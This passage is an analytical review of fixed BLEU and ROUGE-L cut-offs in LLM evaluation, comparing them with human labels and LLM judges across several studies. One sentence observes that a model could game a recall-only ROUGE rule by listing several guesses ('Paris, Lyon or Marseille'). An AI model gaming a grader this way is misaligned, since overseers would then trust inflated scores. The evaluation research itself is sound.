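| 50–60 | Very high quality, adequate and fluent | "Paris is not the capital of France." (59) |
| Over 60 | Often better than human | "Lyon is the capital of France." (81) |

These scales are meant for whole test sets, and only the human translator's score covers one. Even that score drops to the band for significant grammatical errors when it is computed against two references instead of four.

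Other papers repeat the scale with similar reservations. *Leveraging Sentence-oriented Augmentation and Transformer-Based Architecture for Vietnamese-Bahnaric Translation* (2026) gives it in decimals, with the top band starting at 0.60, and strongly advises against comparing scores across languages or collections of texts. *Local Translation Services for Neglected Languages* (2021) compared BLEU with human ratings on 100 German-to-English pairs. Overall, the human ratings corresponded to about half the BLEU-1 score but were consistent with BLEU-3 and BLEU-4. The same translation can therefore fall into two different bands if the scale doesn't specify the n-gram length.

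Some sources leave out the reservations. Galileo's *BLEU and ROUGE*, documentation for another evaluation platform, describes scores of 0.6 to 0.7 as excellent without naming a task or a source. It gives "The ball is blue" and "The ball has a blue color" as an example of two valid translations, but their BLEU score against each other is 0 without smoothing.

### From translations to chatbots and product reviews

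Rosario and Noever (2023), in *Grading Conversational Responses of Chatbots*, applied a scale of this kind to conversation. They asked an OpenAI model 60 questions from Quora and compared each reply with the most popular human answer. On their scale, which they present as typical for language processing, a BLEU score of 0.4 is good and 0.6 is exceptional. Most replies scored poorly, and they concluded that the model's responses fell short of a typical human reaction.

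A simpler explanation for the low scores is that people also answer such questions in many different ways. One question was whether Corvette drivers get more attention from the police. The human answer came from someone who had stopped thousands of cars and said "not really." The model replied that no scientific evidence supported the claim and that police look for speeding and reckless driving. The two answers largely agree but share few phrases. Wording varies even when professionals translate the same text. Koehn's paper shows ten translations of one short Chinese sentence, all different.

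A group at Walmart used a similar threshold for product reviews. Gujral, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CPR*, built a system that suggests phrases to customers who are writing a review. They cite Lavie for the claim that a score above 0.4 indicates high-quality, understandable and fluent translations, although Lavie's tutorial gives 30 and 50. The phrases are not translations of anything, and whether they reach 0.4 depends on the n-gram length:

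| Longest n-gram | Average BLEU of the suggested phrases | Above 0.4? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.778 | yes |
| 2 words | 0.497 | yes |
| 3 words | 0.294 | no |
| 4 words | 0.168 | no |

The same phrases would range from "often better than human" to "hard to get the gist" on Google's scale. In one case study, Gujral and colleagues describe an average score of 0.49 as close to perfect overlap.

*Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* acknowledges that there is no universally accepted threshold, but it cites recent papers for the view that BLEU and ROUGE-L scores above 0.4 indicate very good performance. The texts in this case are recommendations that a model extracted from research articles. The study relies mainly on human checks of 100 recommendations.

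These scales describe a translation system's average output, so they do not justify a cut-off for single answers. A set of translations can average 0.7 even if some of them reverse the meaning of the original. The scales also depend on higher scores meaning better text, which can be false for short answers, as the Paris and Lyon example showed.

There is also no documented link between the scales and the defaults. None of the toolkit pages cites Lavie or Google. A default of 0.7 may have come from a scale, from another toolkit or from a programmer's guess.

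### ROUGE-L thresholds in research on hallucination

Researchers have a similar habit. To test a method for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements by a language model), they need a large set of answers already labeled correct or incorrect. Many produce the labels automatically by comparing each answer with a short reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compiled the rules that four studies from 2024 used to count an answer as correct:

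- Duan, Cheng and colleagues required ROUGE-L or a similarity score based on sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to exceed 0.5.
- Qiu and Miikkulainen required ROUGE-L above 0.3.
- Chen, Liu and colleagues reported results for ROUGE-L above 0.5 and, separately, for an embedding similarity above 0.9.
- Yin and colleagues required ROUGE-L of at least 0.5 and repeated the analysis with 0.3 and with a model that tests whether one text implies another.

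*HaloScope* (2024), which detects hallucinations from a model's internal activity, mainly used BLEURT, a similarity score computed by a trained model. In an additional experiment, it replaced BLEURT with ROUGE-L and set the threshold to 0.5 for consistency with the main experiment. BLEURT and ROUGE-L measure different things, so using the same threshold does not make the two rules equally strict.

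For very short references, these rules mostly limit the length of a correct answer. If the reference is "Paris" and an n-word correct answer contains it, ROUGE-L, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2/(n + 1). A cut-off of 0.5 accepts answers of up to three words, and a cut-off of 0.3 accepts up to five. "The capital of France is Paris" has six words and scores 0.29, so all four studies' ROUGE-L rules would label it a hallucination. "It is Paris" scores exactly 0.5, which is enough for Yin and colleagues but not for Chen and colleagues, who required more than 0.5.

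Cut-offs fitted to human labels can be far lower. Valjakka and colleagues found that, for answers by three models, ROUGE-L agreed best with a human annotator at cut-offs between 0.03 and 0.07, with the lowest value for a model that wrote longer answers. The same arithmetic may explain this. With a one-word reference, a correct answer can pass with up to 27 words at a cut-off of 0.07 and up to 65 words at 0.03.

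*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) sets each detector's threshold so that the detector raises a false alarm on at most 10% of the prompts that did not lead to hallucinations. But the researchers label answers as hallucinations or not using a ROUGE-L threshold that they supply at the start. If that threshold labels wordy correct answers as hallucinations, the 10% limit holds only when false alarms are counted using those mistaken labels.

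### Cut-offs based on human judgments

A literature search up to December 2026 found no study that derives a BLEU cut-off of 0.7 from outputs that people had labeled correct or incorrect. Researchers have fitted BLEU cut-offs to human judgments in a few other settings, with very different results.

The lowest cut-off, a BLEU score of 0.1, comes from *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which language models translated theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Two experts judged whether each statement that compiled had the same meaning as the original theorem. Even at this low cut-off, BLEU rejected a third of the correct statements, and only 23% of the statements it accepted were correct. BLEU's verdicts matched the experts' on 55% of the statements. Rejecting every statement would have matched on about 82%, because only about 18% were correct.

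No cut-off could have made BLEU a good test in this case, because a small change to a formal statement can change its meaning, and one theorem can be stated correctly in many ways. On easier problems from another benchmark, every statement passed the same cut-off, including the 20% that were wrong.

*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined whether machine translation would be usable in an emergency. People rated translations of 42 sentences from each of four languages, including Hindi and Lingala, and the researchers used linear regression to find the BLEU score that matched their minimum rating for usable text. For translation into English, this was 23.49 out of 100, or about 0.23. Using that threshold would have moved several systems and languages from "borderline" to "usable." The threshold applies to whole systems rather than individual translations, and the researchers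 called for more human evaluation before anyone relies on it.

La Cruz found a much higher threshold in a study of 44 interpreting students, reported in an article for the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists. The students interpreted two medical dialogues. Professional interpreters marked omissions, additions and distortions on a copy of the script, then passed or failed each student. La Cruz computed BLEU from the marked scripts. All the students scored above 0.7, which La Cruz describes as "very good" in translation practice, but a pass required about 0.86.

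These scores are higher than ordinary BLEU scores because the assessors did not mark synonyms or changes in sentence structure. Even with harmless differences excluded, the cut-off was unreliable for machine translations of the same dialogues. One translation scored 0.98, and La Cruz's statistical model gave it an 89% chance of passing, but the assessors failed it. La Cruz also gives an example in which the reference names a type of shoulder surgery. A translation that describes it as surgery to rebuild the shoulder scores 0.46, while one that calls it a vasectomy scores 0.60.

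Researchers have used BLEU cut-offs of 0.1 for theorems, 0.23 for emergency translations and 0.86 for interpreters' scripts. Each cut-off depends on the task, the references, how the researchers prepared the texts and what they counted as good enough, so the three do not amount to a general standard.

### Defaults as placeholders

Defenders of the toolkits can reply that nobody should treat a default as a recommendation. Software needs a threshold to return a pass or fail, and a toolkit's developers can't know each user's task. NeuralTrust calls its threshold configurable, Promptfoo shows how to replace the default, and Microsoft's older examples use a different cut-off for almost every score. Microsoft also advises developers to use the LLM judge when meaning matters and overlap scores when exact wording matters.

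This is a fair defense of letting users change the cut-off, but a weaker defense of applying a default before they have done so. A developer who runs the .NET evaluator without choosing a cut-off still gets a pass or a fail, with no indication that the default of 0.5 is arbitrary. The documentation also doesn't explain how to choose a better number, which requires a sample of answers that people have already judged.

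Toolkits could report the score alone until the user sets a cut-off. Promptfoo already does this for the cost of running a model, which users can record without setting a limit. OpenAI's text similarity grader instead requires developers to enter a threshold. This keeps them from using a default without noticing, but they can still copy 0.7 from another tool's manual.

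## Short factual answers tested against human judgement

Two studies have compared ROUGE-L with human judgements of short factual answers. In the first, ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 rejected 77% of the correct answers. In the second, the best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, and with these ROUGE-L accepted 49% of the wrong answers. LLM judges agreed with people much better, although in the second study this depended heavily on the instructions given to the judges. The first study also compared BLEU with an LLM judge's labels, but neither study compared it with human labels.

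### What people accept as the same answer

Voorhees and Tice warned in 2000 that a program can hardly tell whether a difference between two answers matters. Bulian, Buck and colleagues cite this warning in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022). They collected more than 23,000 human ratings of answers to SQuAD questions, leaving out answers that matched a reference exactly. They called a candidate answer equivalent if it contained at least the relevant information in the reference and added nothing misleading or superfluous. A candidate could therefore be better than the reference and still count as equivalent.

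The raters called 55% of the pairs equivalent, and two raters of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Token F1 (single-word overlap) often pointed the other way:

| Question (shortened) | Reference | Candidate | Correct? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Tesla graduate? | no | He never graduated from the university | yes | 0.0 |
| How much will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | yes | 0.0 |
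| What is typical of Southern California's weather, besides sun? | infrequent rain | rain | no | 0.67 |
| How are NP and co-NP believed to be related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | no | 0.84 |

The last answer would pass the cut-off of 0.8 that Alves and Vermeersch used to label their training data.

Bulian and colleagues also found that, among answers that shared at least one word with the reference, the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers was similar at low and high F1 scores. Raising an F1 cut-off from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

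The systems in that study answered with short phrases picked out of a passage, whereas chat models write whole sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) manually checked answers to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. In more than half of the cases where string matching failed, the answer meant the same as the reference.

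Such failures affect some systems more than others. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compares string matching with human marking for five systems. On Natural Questions, string matching understated their accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points, and every system's rank changed. On TriviaQA, the gap was at most 5 points and the ranking stayed the same.

### ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3, a common rule in hallucination research. They put about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and told them to answer "as briefly as possible." The LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the reference and the answer, and labelled the answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as wrong.

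Three people then marked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, with a kappa of 0.80 between them. The published results fit only one set of counts:

| | ROUGE-L at 0.3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 100 of 130 (77%) | 24 of 130 (18%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 of 70 (4%) | 3 of 70 (4%) |
| Kappa with human labels | 0.14 | 0.72 |

ROUGE-L rejected as many wrong answers as the judge did, but four times as many correct ones. Of the 167 answers it rejected, 60% were correct.

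The paper presents these results in terms of detecting hallucinations, so a "false positive" is a false rejection (a correct answer labelled as a hallucination) and a "false negative" is a false acceptance. ROUGE-L detected hallucinations with high recall (0.957) but low precision (0.401). One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which is the opposite of what its own table shows.

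Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the kappa of 0.14 probably understates how well ROUGE-L would do on a random sample. The counts imply that the two disagreed on 76 to 130 of the 200 answers. People agreed with the judge in at least three quarters of those cases.

The results for all the questions show the same pattern, although this comparison doesn't use human labels. The table shows the share of answers each method accepted. "With examples" means the model was first given five questions with very short answers, such as "Paris."

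| Questions, model | ROUGE-L | Judge | ROUGE-L, with examples | Judge, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Llama | 24% | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| NQ-Open, Mistral | 8% | 39% | 21% | 36% |
| SQuAD, Llama | 20% | 25% | 22% | 18% |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 6% | 25% | 16% | 23% |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 59% | 71% | 64% | 69% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 29% | 65% | 54% | 70% |

Without examples, ROUGE-L accepted 8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers and the judge accepted 39%, so ROUGE-L must have rejected at least about four fifths of the answers the judge considered correct. It also made Llama look three times as accurate as Mistral on these questions, while the judge put them only 4 percentage points apart.

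The examples mainly changed the format of the answers. Mistral's pass rate on NQ-Open rose from 8% to 21% under ROUGE-L but fell from 39% to 36% under the judge. A developer relying on ROUGE-L would have concluded that the examples more than doubled the model's accuracy. For Llama with examples on SQuAD, ROUGE-L accepted more answers than the judge did. If the judge was right, at least one in six of the answers ROUGE-L accepted was wrong.

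### BLEU compared with a judge

Janiak and colleagues also measured how well several scores separated the answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the three sets of questions:

| Score | Llama | Mistral | Llama, with examples | Mistral, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
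| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

BERTScore compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves. It did worse than ROUGE in every column, so a score meant to capture meaning is not necessarily a better test. Without examples, ROUGE also beat the other two trained scores.

BLEU came last in every column and did worse with the examples. A likely reason is that unsmoothed BLEU gives 0 to answers of fewer than four words, whether they are right or wrong. If every answer scored 0, AUROC would be 0.5.

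When the researchers used BLEU scores to accept or reject answers, they rejected at least 98% of the wrong answers but also nearly all the correct ones. Rejecting every answer would have worked about as well, because the share of wrong answers was the same among rejected answers as among all answers, at 54% for Llama and 57% for Mistral.

These comparisons treat the judge's labels as correct, although the judge made 27 mistakes on the 200 answers that people checked. That error rate comes from a sample with many disputed cases, and it is too low to explain the gap between BLEU and ROUGE.

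An AUROC above 0.8 also means that ROUGE-L's poor result was partly due to the 0.3 cut-off. Most correct answers scored higher than most wrong ones, but many correct answers still scored below 0.3.

### Lower cut-offs and the opposite error

Valjakka and colleagues searched for the best cut-off using 300 questions, about a third each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models answered every question, and one annotator marked all 900 answers. A second annotator marked 300 of them, and the two annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

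The annotators marked an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail. By this standard, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination even if the question only asked for the capital of France. "I am not sure" is not a hallucination, although most acceptance tests should reject it.

For each model, the researchers tried every ROUGE-L cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that agreed best with the annotator:

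| Model | Best cut-off | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 15 of 166 (9%) | 70 of 134 (52%) | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 27 of 186 (15%) | 44 of 114 (39%) | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 6 of 147 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 0.41 |

Even with these cut-offs, 30% of all the answers ROUGE-L accepted were wrong. The results are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same labels they tested it on. When they chose it on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the remaining third, kappa was between 0.35 and 0.47.

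METEOR did no better overall. Its best cut-offs were between 0.09 and 0.13, far below Microsoft's default of 0.5, and gave a kappa of 0.38 to 0.42. Valjakka and colleagues did not test BLEU.

Some of the acceptances count as false only because the definition of a wrong answer is strict. "Paris, founded in 1887" scores 0.40 against the reference "Paris" and so passes at thresholds of both 0.05 and 0.3. It would be a correct acceptance if only the city mattered.

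The two studies found opposite errors. ROUGE-L mostly rejected correct answers in the first and mostly accepted wrong ones in the second. They used different questions and samples, but much of the contrast comes from the cut-offs, because lowering a cut-off trades false rejections for false acceptances. Suppose the question is "Which novel did F. Scott Fitzgerald publish in 1925?" and the reference is "The Great Gatsby":

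| Candidate | Correct? | ROUGE-L | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Great Gatsby" | yes | 1.00 | pass | pass |
| "In 1925, F. Scott Fitzgerald published The Great Gatsby, a novel set on Long Island and narrated by Nick Carraway." | yes | 0.26 | fail | pass |
| "The Beautiful and Damned" | no | 0.29 | fail | pass |
| "Ulysses" | no | 0.00 | fail | fail |

At a cut-off of 0.3, the test rejects the correct full-sentence answer because 17 of its 20 words are not in the reference. At 0.05, it accepts that answer, but it also accepts the wrong title, *The Beautiful and Damned*, which shares only the word "The" with the reference. No cut-off accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one, because the wrong one scores higher.

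Even a cut-off of 0.3 lets some wrong answers through. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, the reference answer for the number of episodes in a television season is "24 episodes." The model's answer, "23 episodes," scores 0.5.

### How answer length moves the cut-off

For a one-word reference, a correct answer of n words has a ROUGE-L score of 2/(n + 1). If the reference has r words and the answer contains all of them in the same order, the score is

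2r / (n + r)

The answer therefore reaches a cut-off t only if n is at most r(2 − t)/t. With a three-word reference such as "The Great Gatsby," a correct answer can have up to 17 words at a cut-off of 0.3, 82 words at 0.07 and 197 words at 0.03.

Janiak and colleagues found that Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether they were right or wrong. This is because, under the formula, a 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words, and the references in these question sets are usually much shorter.

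Short answers can also fail despite being correct. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Because the reference is only "1813," this 12-word answer scores 0.15. Janiak and colleagues report that the most common error with ROUGE was a low score for a correct but wordy answer like this one.

At a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L's verdicts on Mistral's NQ-Open answers depended heavily on length. Token count alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.93, but predicted the judge's verdicts with an AUROC of only 0.63. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, but far less consistently than ROUGE-L's verdicts implied.

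Researchers also use these verdicts as labels when they compare methods for detecting wrong answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how errors in the labels affect such comparisons. If the errors are unrelated to the methods, all the methods look worse than they are, but their expected ranking stays correct as long as the labels are right often enough. If the labels and a method both depend on answer length, that method can look much better than it is. In the data of Janiak and colleagues, a method based on perplexity (how low a probability the model assigned to its own words) had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L's labels and 0.58 with the judge's.

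Santilli and colleagues also had four annotators mark each of 450 answers by another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They had told the model to reply in "a single brief but complete sentence." The best cut-off for ROUGE-L differed between question sets and depended strongly on how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen cut-off accepted nearly all the answers or rejected nearly all of them, and ROUGE-L's agreement with the annotators disappeared.

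This would also explain why Mistral, which gave longer answers, had the lowest of the three cut-offs Valjakka and colleagues found. A team that changes its model, or just its prompt, may therefore need a new cut-off even if the questions and references stay the same.

One remedy is to use only the recall part of ROUGE-L, the share of the reference that appears in the answer, because extra words don't lower it. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, accepting only answers with a recall of 1 matched human judgement better than the usual ROUGE-L rules did, though not as well as judges did. But a model can exploit this rule by listing several guesses, since "Paris, Lyon or Marseille" has a recall of 1 against the reference "Paris."

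Another remedy is to control the format of the answers. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models for lists of facts, such as the awards a film had won. A program split each list into items and paired them with the items in the reference list, and people marked 3,313 items from three models. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, matched the human marks on 89% of the items at a cut-off of 0.5, with a kappa of 0.74. An LLM judge matched them on 93%, with a kappa of 0.79.

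This is by far the best result for an overlap score in these studies, with an ordinary cut-off of 0.5. The items were mostly names, dates, numbers and titles, which models rarely paraphrase, and the list format kept out explanatory sentences. Abbreviations can still cause errors, as when "NE Patriots" scores only 0.4 against "New England Patriots."

### How far LLM judges can be trusted

If a team replaces an overlap score with an LLM judge, it needs evidence that the judge is accurate. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges on their 900 answers and gave each of them different instructions. One instruction told the judge to reject any answer with a claim that the reference did not support, and not to use outside knowledge. Another told it to reject only answers that contradicted the reference or contained a false specific detail, which was also the annotators' standard. The table shows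 the lowest and highest kappa across the three models that wrote the answers:

| Judge | Reference must support every claim | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

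With the instruction about factual correctness, the four hosted judges (GPT-5.4, Claude and two smaller OpenAI models) reached 0.60 to 0.78. ROUGE-L reached 0.40 to 0.48 with its best cut-offs, and the two human annotators reached 0.81.

With the other instruction, GPT-5.4 accepted only 3 of Mistral's 300 answers and rejected 144 of the 147 correct ones. With the factual instruction, it rejected 40 correct answers and accepted 17 wrong ones.

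The reason is similar to ROUGE-L's problem with long answers. A short reference cannot support the true details that a model adds. When the researchers removed these details from a set of answers, the share of correct answers rejected under the stricter instruction fell from 53% to 23%.

The factual instruction was also longer and more structured, which might have explained its success. To check this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a long version of both instructions and gave all four to GPT-5-mini. The short and long factual versions reached a kappa of 0.71 and 0.74, while the short and long versions that required support from the reference reached 0.41 and 0.31. Agreement depended on how the prompt defined a wrong answer, and adding detail made little difference or even reduced agreement.

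The stricter instruction suits a system that must answer only from documents it has retrieved, where an unsupported claim is a failure even if it is true. But a one-word reference answer such as "Paris" is not such a document, and a developer who wants to know whether answers are true needs the other instruction.

Other studies have found close agreement between judges and people. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between human annotators was 0.80, and the judges classed as human-like scored between 0.78 and 0.82. That range is narrow partly because a judge had to be close to the human average to be included in that group. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), people checked 100 short answers and disagreed with the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, on fewer than 6%.

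Small judges are less dependable. With the factual instruction, Llama 3 8B accepted 117 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers and reached a kappa of 0.22, about half of what ROUGE-L achieved on the same answers with its best cut-off. All seven judges, including Llama 3 8B, had passed a preliminary check with six simple cases, so passing a few easy examples is not enough to show that a judge works.

Even the three judges that agreed best with the annotator did worse on longer answers. They disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Santilli and colleagues recommend judges over overlap scores, but note that judges need much more computing power and advise checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

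## Long answers and explanations with many good wordings

Nearly every correct answer to "What is the capital of France?" contains the word "Paris," but a good explanation can be worded in many ways. Two good explanations may share a few common words but no four-word sequence, so an excellent answer can get a BLEU score close to zero. In three studies of long or open-ended answers, every model's average BLEU was below 0.06, while the toolkits' default cut-offs start at 0.5.

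Suppose the question is "Why is the sky blue?" and the reference is "Sunlight contains all colors. Air molecules scatter blue light more than red light, so blue light reaches us from every direction."

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "The gases in the atmosphere deflect short wavelengths much more strongly than long ones. Blue therefore comes at us from all over the sky." | yes | 0.00 (0.02 with 0.1 for zero counts) |
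| "Sunlight contains all colors. Air molecules scatter red light more than blue light, so blue light reaches us from every direction." | no | 0.80 |

The correct candidate shares 8 of its 26 tokens with the reference, but only one two-token sequence ("us from") and no longer ones. The wrong candidate swaps "red" and "blue" in the second sentence, which reverses the physics, yet 13 of its 21 four-token sequences still match the reference.

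### Answers to Reddit questions

Two related papers measured how low the scores are for real models. The first, *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, February 2026), put 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit to four open models and asked for answers of under 50 words. A Llama model wrote the reference for each question by summarizing the forum's replies. Average BLEU ranged from 0.0006 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.0068 for Mistral 7B. Because scores cannot be negative, Mistral's average means that at most 1.4% of its answers can have reached 0.5.

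The low scores are partly due to the references. When asked "What's the strangest unsolved mystery?", Gemma named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference begins "The replies present various enigmatic cases" and then lists the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. It describes a discussion instead of answering the question, and it doesn't mention Earhart. Gemma's answer is reasonable, but its BLEU-1 score is 0.003.

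Krishnappa and colleagues found an average sentence-embedding similarity above 99% for every model and concluded that the models preserved the meaning of the references in different words. But the Earhart answer scored 99.5% although it names a different mystery, and a bare list of office words scored 98% against a summary of a discussion about workplace vocabulary. A measure that is this high for almost everything can't show that the answers were good. The study shows that the usual cut-offs would reject nearly all of the answers, but because nobody rated their quality, it doesn't show how many of those rejections would be mistakes.

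The second paper, *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, June 2026), replaced the summaries with the replies themselves. It compared each model's answers to 11,528 questions with every direct reply (a median of 14 per question) and kept the highest score. As a baseline, it also scored each question's replies against the same model's answer to a different question.

| Model | Average length in words | BLEU, answer to the same question | BLEU, answer to a different question |
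|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 15.1 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

Mismatched answers get about half the BLEU score of real ones on average. However, the gap between the two columns is less than half the standard deviation of the real answers' scores for every model, so even a very low cut-off would probably misclassify many answers. Ordinary wrong answers are harder to detect than mismatched ones because they are at least about the right subject and use some of the same words.

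The table also shows that length affects scores. Qwen's mismatched answers average 0.021, almost as high as Granite's real ones. Smoothing can account for much of this. With 0.1 in place of each zero count and no brevity penalty, a 12-word answer that shares a quarter of its words with a reply, but no two-word sequence, scores 0.022. A 32-word answer with the same overlap scores 0.010. Half of Qwen's real answers score 0.023 or less, which is about what smoothing alone would produce.

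The five models had similar overlap scores, with average BLEU-1 ranging only from 0.21 to 0.23. This may be because the models were about equally good, not because the score missed a difference. Krishnappa and colleagues also had three LLM judges rate the answers to 1,000 of the questions, and the ratings differed little in how well the models reflected the replies.

The judges gave real answers average relevance scores of 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5, and mismatched answers 1.2. Yet Granite's highest BLEU score for any question was 0.56, so a cut-off of 0.7 would reject all 11,528 of its answers. The relevance scores don't measure correctness, and many of these questions ask for opinions, but a cut-off that rejects every answer can't be used to separate good answers from bad ones.

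### What human ratings add

A low average score rules out a high cut-off, but a low cut-off could still work. If good answers scored 0.04 and bad ones 0.01, a cut-off of 0.02 would separate them. Testing whether better answers score higher requires both scores and human ratings for the same answers.

An older study of technical support has ratings for a small sample. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Empower Large Language Model to Perform Better on Industrial Domain-Specific Question Answering*, collected questions about Microsoft products from a public forum, where the accepted answers averaged 382 tokens. They tried several ways of supplying GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with background knowledge, and average BLEU was between 0.035 and 0.056 for all of them. Five people with experience in the field then ranked the answers from three of these methods for 30 questions:

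| Method | Ranked first by people | BLEU with GPT-4 | ROUGE-L with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13% | 0.038 | 0.174 |
| Model with retrieved documents | 20% | 0.046 | 0.181 |
| Model advised by a smaller, specialized model | 77% | 0.056 | 0.183 |

People clearly preferred the third method, although the overlap scores differed by less than 0.02. BLEU ranked the methods in the same order as people did, so its averages gave some information about which method was best, but none about which individual answers to accept. In one case, a user asked whether someone with a cloud-only account could log on to a computer that also belonged to the company's own network. The correct answer was no, but GPT-4 with retrieved documents answered yes and suggested checking the configuration. In answers of this length, the word that decides correctness is a tiny part of what BLEU counts.

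Guelman, Xavier and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Document Code*, provide the ratings needed to judge a cut-off. They had GPT-3.5 write new comments for code from three Java projects, and two developers compared 709 of these with the original comments. The table shows the results for comments on methods, which are the individual functions in a Java program:

| Human rating of the new comment | Median BLEU |
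|---|---|
| Not equivalent to the original | 0.18 |
| Needs major changes | 0.28 |
| Needs minor changes | 0.30 |
| Equivalent | 0.33 |
| Equivalent, with useful additional information | 0.20 |

Scores rise with quality until the last row, the comments rated better than the originals, where they fall almost to the level of the wrong comments. These better comments made up 22% of all the rated comments. In one example, the original comment described a class only as a simple property descriptor. The model's comment described what information the class holds and what its methods do, and it scored 0.07.

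Guelman and colleagues cite Lavie's translation tutorial for the view that a BLEU score of 0.3 is the minimum for acceptable results. A cut-off of 0.3 would reject more than half of the best comments on methods. A cut-off of 0.2 would accept about half of them, but also more than half of the comments that need major changes. The rank correlation between BLEU and the human ratings was 0.25 without the best comments and 0.08 with them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

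### Botany and oceanography

In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to answer questions about French descriptions of plants. A biodiversity expert rated 100 answers from 1 to 5. The average BLEU score was 0.51, far higher than for the Reddit answers, because most of the answers were short and taken from the description. But BLEU's correlation with accuracy was only about 0.22, compared with 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore.

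Three of the answers, translated into English, show how the scores can mislead:

| Question | Reference | Candidate | Accuracy, completeness | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What color are the hairs under the leaflets? | The hairs are white. | The underside of the leaflets is covered with semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs. | 5, 5 | 0.02 |
| What is the base of the leaves like? | Wedge-shaped, followed by a description of the tip | The base of the leaves is wedge-shaped. | 5, 5 | 0.08 |
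| Which organs does the description mention? | A list of eight organs | A list of nine organs that omits the peduncle (flower stalk) | 5, 4 | 0.51 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, only the incomplete answer passes. The first candidate fails because it includes more than the reference, and the second fails because it omits the tip of the leaf, which the question didn't ask about.

The correlation of 0.22 is low partly because nearly all the accuracy ratings were high. They averaged 4.74 out of 5, so there were few wrong answers for BLEU to detect, and correlations are usually low when ratings vary little. The ratings also came from a single expert. Nainia and colleagues warn that high scores can hide serious factual errors, but the expert gave all three of their published examples full marks for accuracy, so these examples are evidence only of false rejections.

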